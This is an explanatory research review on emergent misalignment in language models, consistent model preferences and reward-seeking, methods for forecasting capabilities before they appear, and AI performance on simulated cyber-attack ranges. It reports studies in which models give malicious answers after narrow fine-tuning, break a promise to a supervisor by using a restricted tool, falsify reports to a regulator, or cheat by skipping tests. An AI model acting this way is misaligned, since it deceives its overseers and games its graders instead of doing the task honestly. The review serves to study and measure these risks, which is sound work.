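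Later experiments support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights. By steering single features, they made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origin of these features, and found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature with the opposite effect, associated with giving helpful explanations. This feature weakened the most in misaligned models, and strengthening it again reduced the misalignment score to below 1 per cent. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report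 that a direction in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models causes the misbehaviour, which they tested by transplanting the direction from one model to another.

The account doesn't explain why a model changes more broadly instead of only learning to write bad code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning task, looking for a solution that fitted the training data equally well but did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong example. This would be expected if the broad change were easier to learn than the narrow one, though they tested only one task. They also found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

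Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues tested in 2025 whether a model becomes misaligned suddenly. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice, training only a tiny add-on to a single layer. The direction in which the add-on pushed the model's activity rotated within a short stretch of training, and misaligned behaviour developed in the same period. The change in behaviour was clearest when they amplified the add-on's effect. This sudden change happened during one training run, so it does not show that misalignment appears abruptly as models get larger.

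Emergent misalignment was therefore unexpected and, in at least one set-up, fairly abrupt, and researchers have explained much of it. It is less clear whether it involves a goal. The idea that the model is playing a villain meets Broad's second condition rather well, since it led researchers to look for a matching internal part and they found one. But playing a character is not the same as having a goal, and the malicious answers do not all aim at one outcome. In the models that Wang and colleagues studied, the tendency was also easy to remove, since fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

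Good behaviour can spread in the same way, from a few training situations to many others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered. Whether people call the result misalignment depends on what the training rewarded.

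### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that AI systems develop values of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and presented them in pairs to 23 language models, which had to answer A or B to show which event they would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered A would count as indifferent.

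From the answers, the researchers estimated a utility for each event, which is a number that represents how strongly the model favours it. Their formula is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an event's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

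The formula fits well only if the choices are consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three. The largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also gave firmer answers, and utilities predicted their choices more accurately.

Mazeika and colleagues call this surprising and conclude that value systems have emerged in a meaningful sense. They do not claim that the change was abrupt, since the fit between utilities and choices rose steadily with scale. Larger models' utilities were also more alike, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. They also found that simple classifiers could predict an event's utility from a model's internal activity, and that this worked better in larger models.

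But consistency is weak evidence of values. A program that always picked the longer of two descriptions would never produce a cycle. Its choices would fit a utility function perfectly, but nobody would say it valued long descriptions or would act to bring them about. A language model might similarly rank events by how pleasant they sound, or by what its training text suggests a decent assistant would say. Small models may be inconsistent partly because they misunderstand the questions, so some of the greater consistency of larger models may reflect better reading comprehension.

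Another problem is that the forced choice has no option for rating two events equally good or declining to compare them. If a model leans even slightly towards one, perhaps because of the wording, the method can record this as a preference.

These problems matter most for the study's best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers fitted a curve for each country,

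*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, and worked out which numbers had equal utility. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. When that quotient is 2.3, the rate is ten to one, but when it is half as large, the rate is only about three to one. Small errors in the utilities can therefore become large errors in the exchange rate. GPT-4o never had to make such a trade, and Mazeika and colleagues say that a model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

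The researchers did two experiments that partly answer the objection that the choices are superficial. In one, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. In the other, they used 20 scenarios in which a starting situation could lead to a good or bad ending. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations matched the chances of reaching the better ending, but the match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances. This is evidence that the rankings reflect some knowledge of how events lead to one another. However, it is still evidence about what models write when asked. A tendency to bring about an outcome would have to show up when a model is carrying out a task.

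### Reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether models learn to pursue whatever they expect the grader to reward. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers want.

Their solution was to change what the model had learned about the grader:

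1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code, and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used a given style. If the difference followed the grader's supposed preference, the model was siding with the grader.

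The documents need to name a second authority. If they mentioned only the grader, a model might adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users would like it too.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little.

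In another test, where the choice mattered, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

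Before it was fine-tuned on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition, so the documents about completing the task did not make it dishonest. It became much more honest once it had learned from documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a similar result when the model had to choose whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

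This is better evidence of a goal than consistent answers to a questionnaire, because the researchers used the supposed goal to predict how behaviour would change under an intervention. They checked the method on three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. Another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

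Reward-seeking was not a surprise, because Ajeya Cotra had described the possibility in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith had in 2023. As far as anyone can tell, it also did not appear abruptly. The coding results show an upward trend over several checkpoints. The promise test covered only two checkpoints, which is too few to show whether the rise was gradual or abrupt.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. But Højmark and colleagues' evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model, so a failed replication deserves some weight.

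### Why traits spread during training

A grader doesn't have to reward a trait for the trait to become more common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this works using the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that anyone can identify from the text of an answer, it says

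change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and *s*

Here *s* is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, and ω is the factor by which a training step changes that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. (A second term is needed for traits measured inside the model, where the measurement itself can change.)

Suppose a grader rewards only correct answers, but a model's correct answers happen to agree with the user more often than its wrong ones do.

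| Kind of answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, disagrees | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

The model's rate of agreement rises from 40 to 44 per cent in one step, even though the grader did not score agreement. If this continued for many steps, the model could become noticeably more agreeable.

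Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and they rewarded it only for correct answers. The share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 per cent across runs. The researchers then measured how far a wrong hint could sway the model on 512 other questions, and the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

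The equation is true by definition, so a close match is less impressive than it may seem. Calculating ω requires the models from both before and after the training step. The equation can therefore show that a trait spread because it accompanied rewarded answers, but it cannot by itself predict which traits will spread this way. Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as a mechanism for emergent misalignment, but they tracked different traits.

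*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, before reinforcement learning began, how much it would strengthen a behaviour. The developers estimated how common the behaviour already was and how much better than the alternatives it would score. In their formula, the behaviour's gain from each batch of training is proportional to the product of these two estimates. A behaviour found in 10 per cent of answers would thus grow ten times as fast at first as an equally well-rewarded one found in 1 per cent. The developers found this more accurate than looking only at how common the behaviour was, and they compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs.

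The same reasoning suggests why reward-seeking might spread. If a model is trained on a hundred kinds of task, each with its own useful habit, each habit is rewarded in only one kind, whereas working out what the grader will score highly could be rewarded in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It is meant to help developers address the causes of misaligned traits.

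*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. In the model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking can be offset by multiplying the variety of training by roughly the same factor each time. If real training works like this, developers who gradually add new tasks could make reward-seeking dominant without changing anything else. This is still a hypothesis, and the failed replication on Olmo 3 neither confirms nor refutes it.

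### Surprise and irreducibility

Emergent misalignment surprised researchers and reward-seeking did not, because of what people had thought of beforehand. We can learn little from this about how the two phenomena differ. In both cases, a training algorithm adjusted a model's parameters by ordinary arithmetic.

Chalmers's definition of weak emergence includes surprise, so emergent misalignment counted as weakly emergent on his view, at least in early 2025. It may count less clearly now that researchers expect it and can increase or reduce it by steering a feature. A phenomenon can also stop being emergent in Lewes's sense as researchers learn more about it, but not in Broad's sense. Researchers partly explained emergent misalignment within months, which is a reason to think the original puzzlement reflected ignorance about how models represent characters.

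These explanations are all incomplete. Researchers have found internal features behind emergent misalignment, but do not fully understand why training strengthens them so readily. They have a plausible account of why training would favour reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues measured it through behaviour and did not identify a mechanism inside o3. The link between consistent preferences and pretraining data remains a guess.

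### Is "goal" the right word?

One can object that the word "goal" overstates any of this behaviour. People who have goals usually want something, can say what it is and keep pursuing it when circumstances change. A language model may have only a collection of habits that look like a goal from outside. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model might always mark difficult software tests as ones to skip and so earn a high score by cheating. An observer might conclude that the model was seeking reward, although it had learned only one trick and had no representation of the grader.

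Defenders of the word can reply that they are not attributing feelings. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" for internal features that shape behaviour across many environments, and explicitly does not claim that models have felt desires. This is close to Broad's approach, since his definition covers watches. On this usage, saying that a model has a goal is a hypothesis about how it will behave in new situations, which can be tested on the skipping model. If it were convinced that the tests no longer affected its score, it would stop skipping them if it had been seeking reward, but would continue if skipping were a fixed habit.

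The reply works only for situations in which someone has done such a test. Højmark and colleagues accept this and treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, because the same model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. They also cannot tell whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further changes to its parameters. Both kinds of model would behave alike while a grader was present but might behave very differently once it was gone.

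Betley, who helped discover emergent misalignment, now doubts that the usual vocabulary is good enough. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), he suggests describing models by their "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that influence what a model does and that particular contexts can activate. In these terms, the late o3 checkpoint could have a pattern of checking what the grader rewards, active in coding tasks and perhaps elsewhere. This is a weaker claim than "o3 wants reward", and researchers would still have to find out how widely the pattern applies.

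## Can an ability be forecast before any model shows it?

Developers can usually forecast a large model's pretraining loss from smaller training runs, but they cannot tell from the loss what the model will be able to do. If smaller models already score well above chance on a test, developers can often extend the trend. If they all score close to zero, there is no trend to extend, and very different forecasts fit the data equally well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The formula predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would solve nearly every problem, but the model solved only 12 per cent.

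To get round this problem, researchers look for some other measurement on which weak models differ, even though their ordinary scores do not.

### Counting rare successes

A model may score zero only because it had too few attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average. The table shows what researchers would see if they let it try many times.

| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of seeing none | Typical error in the estimated rate |
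|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | over 300% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 10 | almost 0 | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 0 | 10% |

Researchers need about 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing any success, and about 100,000 for a usable estimate. Ten successes are enough to distinguish this model from one that succeeds three times as often. If researchers only want the average rate over a test, they can spread the attempts over its questions, for example by making 100 attempts at each of 1,000 questions.

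Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) based a method called PassUntil on this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They sample answers to a question until *r* of them are correct, and estimate the success rate as *r*/*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts. Easy questions take few attempts, which leaves more computing time for hard ones. To limit the total computation, they set *r* to 1 or 2 and usually stop after 100,000 attempts.

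Stopping this early makes the estimates unreliable. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 but the model happens to succeed on its hundredth attempt, the estimate is 1 in 100. Lucky results like this raise the average estimate over many such questions to about 9 in 10,000 when *r* is 1, and about 2 in 10,000 when *r* is 2.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used each to forecast the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their formula was

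success rate = exp(−*cN*⁻ᵅ)

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants fitted to the smaller models. Some questions become easy much sooner than others, so they fitted a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models almost never got right, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

| Task | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
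|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs (first series) | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing short programs (second series) | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Working out dates (second series) | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji (second series) | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05 per cent error that Hu and colleagues report in their abstract is the smallest of four. Such a close match is probably partly luck, because estimates based on one or two successes per question are much less precise than that. The forecasts were also short-range, since the target models used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit. Still, they show that success rates well below 1 per cent can follow a predictable curve.

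Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates grew faster than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits for the same task, and that a circuit that improves quickly with model size eventually overtakes the others. They fitted the data well with a two-circuit formula, but chose it after seeing the results. If they are right, a forecast based on small models could miss a circuit that matters only in large ones.

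PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide any rarer successes that come from ability.

### Fine-tuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training a model on examples of a task moves the point at which scores begin to rise. A fine-tuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more training examples move the threshold further. They use this to work backwards:

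1. Take checkpoints of a small model that scores at chance, and fine-tune copies of them on different numbers of examples.
2. For each number of examples, *D*, find the threshold *E* by fitting the formula score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0). Here *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score below the threshold and *A* is how steeply scores rise beyond it.
3. Describe how the threshold moves with a second formula, *E* = *k*(log *D*)ᵅ + *C*, where *k*, α and *C* are constants. (In practice, Snell and colleagues fit both formulas at once.)
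4. Reduce *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Using only checkpoints of the smallest model, they predicted the threshold to within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it succeeded using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the threshold. The factor was 3.9 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but only 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on a common-sense test.

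Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check at the time. Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved the difficult programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and even the 70-billion-parameter model solved just 0.16 per cent. By fine-tuning these models, Snell and colleagues estimated that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Loss differs by only 0.15 between 70 and 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 in the forecast loss would mean a large error in model size at that scale.

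The method needs training examples for the task. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and used a separate set of questions for scoring. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already has. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

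### Predicting one score from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used language models' scores on standard benchmarks to predict their performance on other tasks. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97 per cent.

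They then predicted scores on other tasks with an S-shaped function of these three measures. In most tests they fitted the function to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest LLaMA 2 model, and checked it on 30 trained with more. It predicted the stronger models' scores well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and much better than training compute did. Compute predicts scores poorly across model families because some developers get more ability from the same amount. In a separate test on two benchmarks for agents, the function predicted GPT-4's scores from those of weaker models.

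In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on models that did not yet exist. By September they had 20 new models to test, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the formulas again predicted the scores on the four tasks well.

These formulas can't be used on their own before a model exists, because they require the model's scores on the standard benchmarks. A developer would first have to predict those scores from training compute, which Ruan and colleagues found possible only within a single model family. The formulas also require some of the weaker models to do slightly better than chance on the target task. They are most useful for predicting the results of an expensive test from those of cheap ones.

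### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier. They give the model part of a solution and measure how its score changes with the amount of help, which they call the hint level, *H*. At a hint level of 0 the test is unchanged. They tried three kinds of hint:

- **Truncation** shows the model the beginning of a worked solution. At *H* = 0.3 it sees the first 30 per cent.
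- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some words hidden. At *H* = 0.3 it sees a random 30 per cent of the words.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The program multiplies the teacher's logits by *H* and adds them to the small model's.

For truncation and masking, they removed the final answer from the solutions so that the model could not simply copy it.

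In an example of logit mixing with two possible tokens, the small model gives the wrong token a logit of 2 and the right token 0, and the teacher gives the wrong token 0 and the right token 4. On its own, the small model picks the right token 12 per cent of the time. At *H* = 0.5, both tokens have a total of 2, so the chance of picking the right one is 50 per cent. At *H* = 1, the wrong token has a total of 2 and the right token 4, so the chance is 88 per cent.

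The main experiments used Delphi, a set of open models built for studying scaling and trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 per cent on GSM8K. Given the solution with half its words masked, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored more than 7 per cent, and larger models generally scored higher.

Van Adrichem and colleagues describe all these scores with a single formula, the floored sigmoid law:

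accuracy = max(floor, bottom + (top − bottom) × σ(β₁*c* + β₂*H* + β₃))

The terms have the following meanings:

- *c* is the logarithm of training compute to base 10, so it increases by 1 when compute increases tenfold.
- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- "Bottom" and "top" are the levels between which the S-shaped curve runs. The top can be below 100 per cent.
- The floor is the lowest accuracy the formula allows. It keeps the prediction flat until the S-shaped curve rises above it.
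- β₁ and β₂ determine how much compute and hints help, and β₃ moves the whole curve left or right.

The formula treats compute and hints as interchangeable. Suppose β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 3. Ten times more compute adds 1.5 to the sum inside σ, and so does raising the hint level by 0.5. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and given a hint level of 0.5 would then score the same as a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP and given no hint. The researchers fit the formula to small models at many hint levels, then set *H* to 0 and *c* to the large model's value.

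With logit mixing and models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the forecast from hinted scores came within 3 points of the 10²³ FLOP model's actual GSM8K score of 25.9 per cent. A standard law fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOP. The hinted forecast extended to a thousand times the compute of the largest model it was based on, compared with about four times for fine-tuning.

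Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested masking and truncation on families of post-trained models from Alibaba and Google, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Over all three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts was more accurate than the standard formula in 17 of 19 comparisons. For the Qwen2.5 model that the standard formula had predicted would solve nearly everything, the average forecast was off by 3 points.

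These results call for caution for several reasons. Delphi is the only one of the five families designed as a scaling series with a single training recipe, so the other four are a less clean test. The main comparisons leave out cases where every model in a family scored zero or every model scored above zero. On Delphi, masking alone forecast too low and truncation too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. The results also depended on averaging several random seeds. With one seed for each amount of compute, the average error of logit mixing was 10.2 points instead of 3.3.

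The method also requires problems with worked solutions. GSM8K includes them, but for the other two tests van Adrichem and colleagues got them from much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed a correct solution to each. To forecast an ability that no model has, people would have to write the solutions. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the small model. For the post-trained families, the teacher was a larger model from the same family, and the forecasts were poor.

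Nobody has yet tested hinted forecasts on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the start of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. They note that another group has used a similar method to rank models before post-training, but ranking models is easier than forecasting their scores. A cheap method would be especially useful for agentic tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a long cybersecurity test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million.

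### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Wei and colleagues noticed in 2022 that larger models can give more probability to wrong options as well as right ones. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues show how much this harms forecasts. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

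A study of five model families on twelve benchmarks measured how closely models' results on each question followed their training compute. On one set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. That share fell to about 40 per cent when the probability was calculated over the listed options only, and fell further when each answer was scored as right or wrong. The Brier score, which gives partial credit, did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

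Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because whether a wrong option matters depends on how close it is to the right one on that question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found some hope for this, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

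### Irregular trends

A trend can also fail when small models do score above chance. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores closely followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores jumped, fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose and then fell.

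They also found that seemingly unimportant choices can reverse a conclusion. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text appeared to learn a question-answering task sooner than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code instead. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, three showed clearly different trends. For example, one group used fewer answer options on a common-sense test, and its scores rose and fell while the other group's rose steadily.

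The tasks outside the 39 per cent may still be predictable, because Lourie and colleagues tested only one kind of formula, and a sudden rise that doesn't fit it might fit an S-shaped curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues avoided choosing a formula. They trained a small neural network on the records of many training runs to predict how scores on 66 tasks would develop. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped laws, even though they gave those laws the true future loss. The S-shaped laws' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on familiar ones. However, the network needs data from the first 20 per cent of a training run, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start one.

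Even the loss of small models follows a clear trend only when the models are well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as how fast the parameters change. When they tried 4 settings per model size, they found no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Good settings are rarer for small models, so a badly tuned small model can mislead a forecaster more than a badly tuned large one. They also warn that small errors in a fitted law grow with extrapolation.

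### Post-training and drift over time

All these forecasts assume that developers will build the next model much as they built the last. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested how long this assumption holds. Using thousands of post-trained open models, they estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed. They then checked whether about 98 per cent of the models released in the following months also scored below that level.

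On four of six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, the share was within 2 points of 98 per cent. On hard mathematics problems, too many later models exceeded the line, and it kept moving up. Models with only pretraining scored far below the line in mathematics but close to it on a test of knowledge. Post-training therefore seems to matter much more for mathematics than for knowledge, and a forecast based on pretraining alone would miss improvements from post-training.

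Zhang and colleagues compared earlier and later models only where their compute overlapped, so they tested whether a pattern lasts, not whether it extends to larger models. A line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points in the share of models below it. Accounting for compute reduced that error to 2.2 points, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

Pretraining compute also doesn't reflect how people use a finished model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and no law based on pretraining compute could have predicted the difference.

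### Forecasts and later fits

Most of these results come from models that already existed. The researchers hid the scores of the larger models, fitted a formula to the rest and compared its predictions with the hidden scores. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to all the scores, but weaker than a real forecast, because researchers can adjust a method until it predicts the hidden scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, examined scores from the full range of Delphi models before choosing the floored sigmoid law.

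| Method | Target | Did the forecast come first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rare successes | Models with 2.4 billion parameters | Yes, for the programming task | Relative errors of 0.05% to 19% |
| Fine-tuning, four benchmarks | Larger OpenLLaMA models | No | Thresholds within 0.1 in loss |
| Fine-tuning, APPS | A larger LLaMA 2 model | Yes | Unchecked |
| General ability measures | 20 models released later | The formulas did, but they need the new model's other scores | Predicted scores close to the actual ones |
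| Hints | Larger models in five families | No | Median error of 4.3 points |

Hu and colleagues' forecast for programming is the only one in the table that researchers made before training the model and then checked. They extrapolated by a factor of about 2.6 in compute, and the smaller models already had small but measurable success rates.

Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models with 1,000 times less compute, but on tasks where the smaller models already did better than chance. According to Hu and colleagues, OpenAI did not reveal its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities.

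Snell and colleagues' forecast for APPS is closer to what a developer would want, because APPS is a hard task that existing models almost always failed. But the forecast applies to a larger model trained on the same text as LLaMA 2, and Meta changed the training text for its next family of models.

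## What does this mean for forecasting dangerous capabilities?

Whether an ability is strongly or weakly emergent makes little difference to the people who have to prepare for it. Broad's archangel could have deduced ritonavir's second crystal form from the laws of physics, but Abbott still had to withdraw its capsules. Similarly, a hospital needs someone to foresee a model's hacking skills early enough for the hospital to repair its systems. It does not help that a perfect calculator could have worked out those skills from the model's training data.

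Weak emergence can surprise people more often than the kind Broad described. He thought chemists could rely on a trans-ordinal law once they had discovered it, because one sample of silver chloride behaves like the next. Each new language model has different weights, so tests of one model don't establish what its successor will do. But if an ability follows from facts developers already have, better methods may give earlier warning of it, whereas no method could reveal a trans-ordinal law in advance.

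### When harm needs a whole chain of steps

Many serious harms require a long series of steps, and an attacker who gets stuck halfway through a company's network may achieve nothing. The relevant measure is then the success rate on the whole attack, which can jump in the same way as exact-match accuracy.

Attackers who can try again do not need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At 1 per cent per attempt, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance. A model's ability may therefore be dangerous when used by a patient attacker well before tests show the model succeeding reliably.

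Defenders can use the same arithmetic. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model can do all of them perfectly, and a security team has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it at each one. The attack succeeds only 19 per cent of the time, and a failed attempt warns the team. A test without active defenders can make an attack look much easier than it would be on a well-guarded network.

### The UK's simulated networks

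The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its tests include cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

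AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers had left a way in for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

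| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
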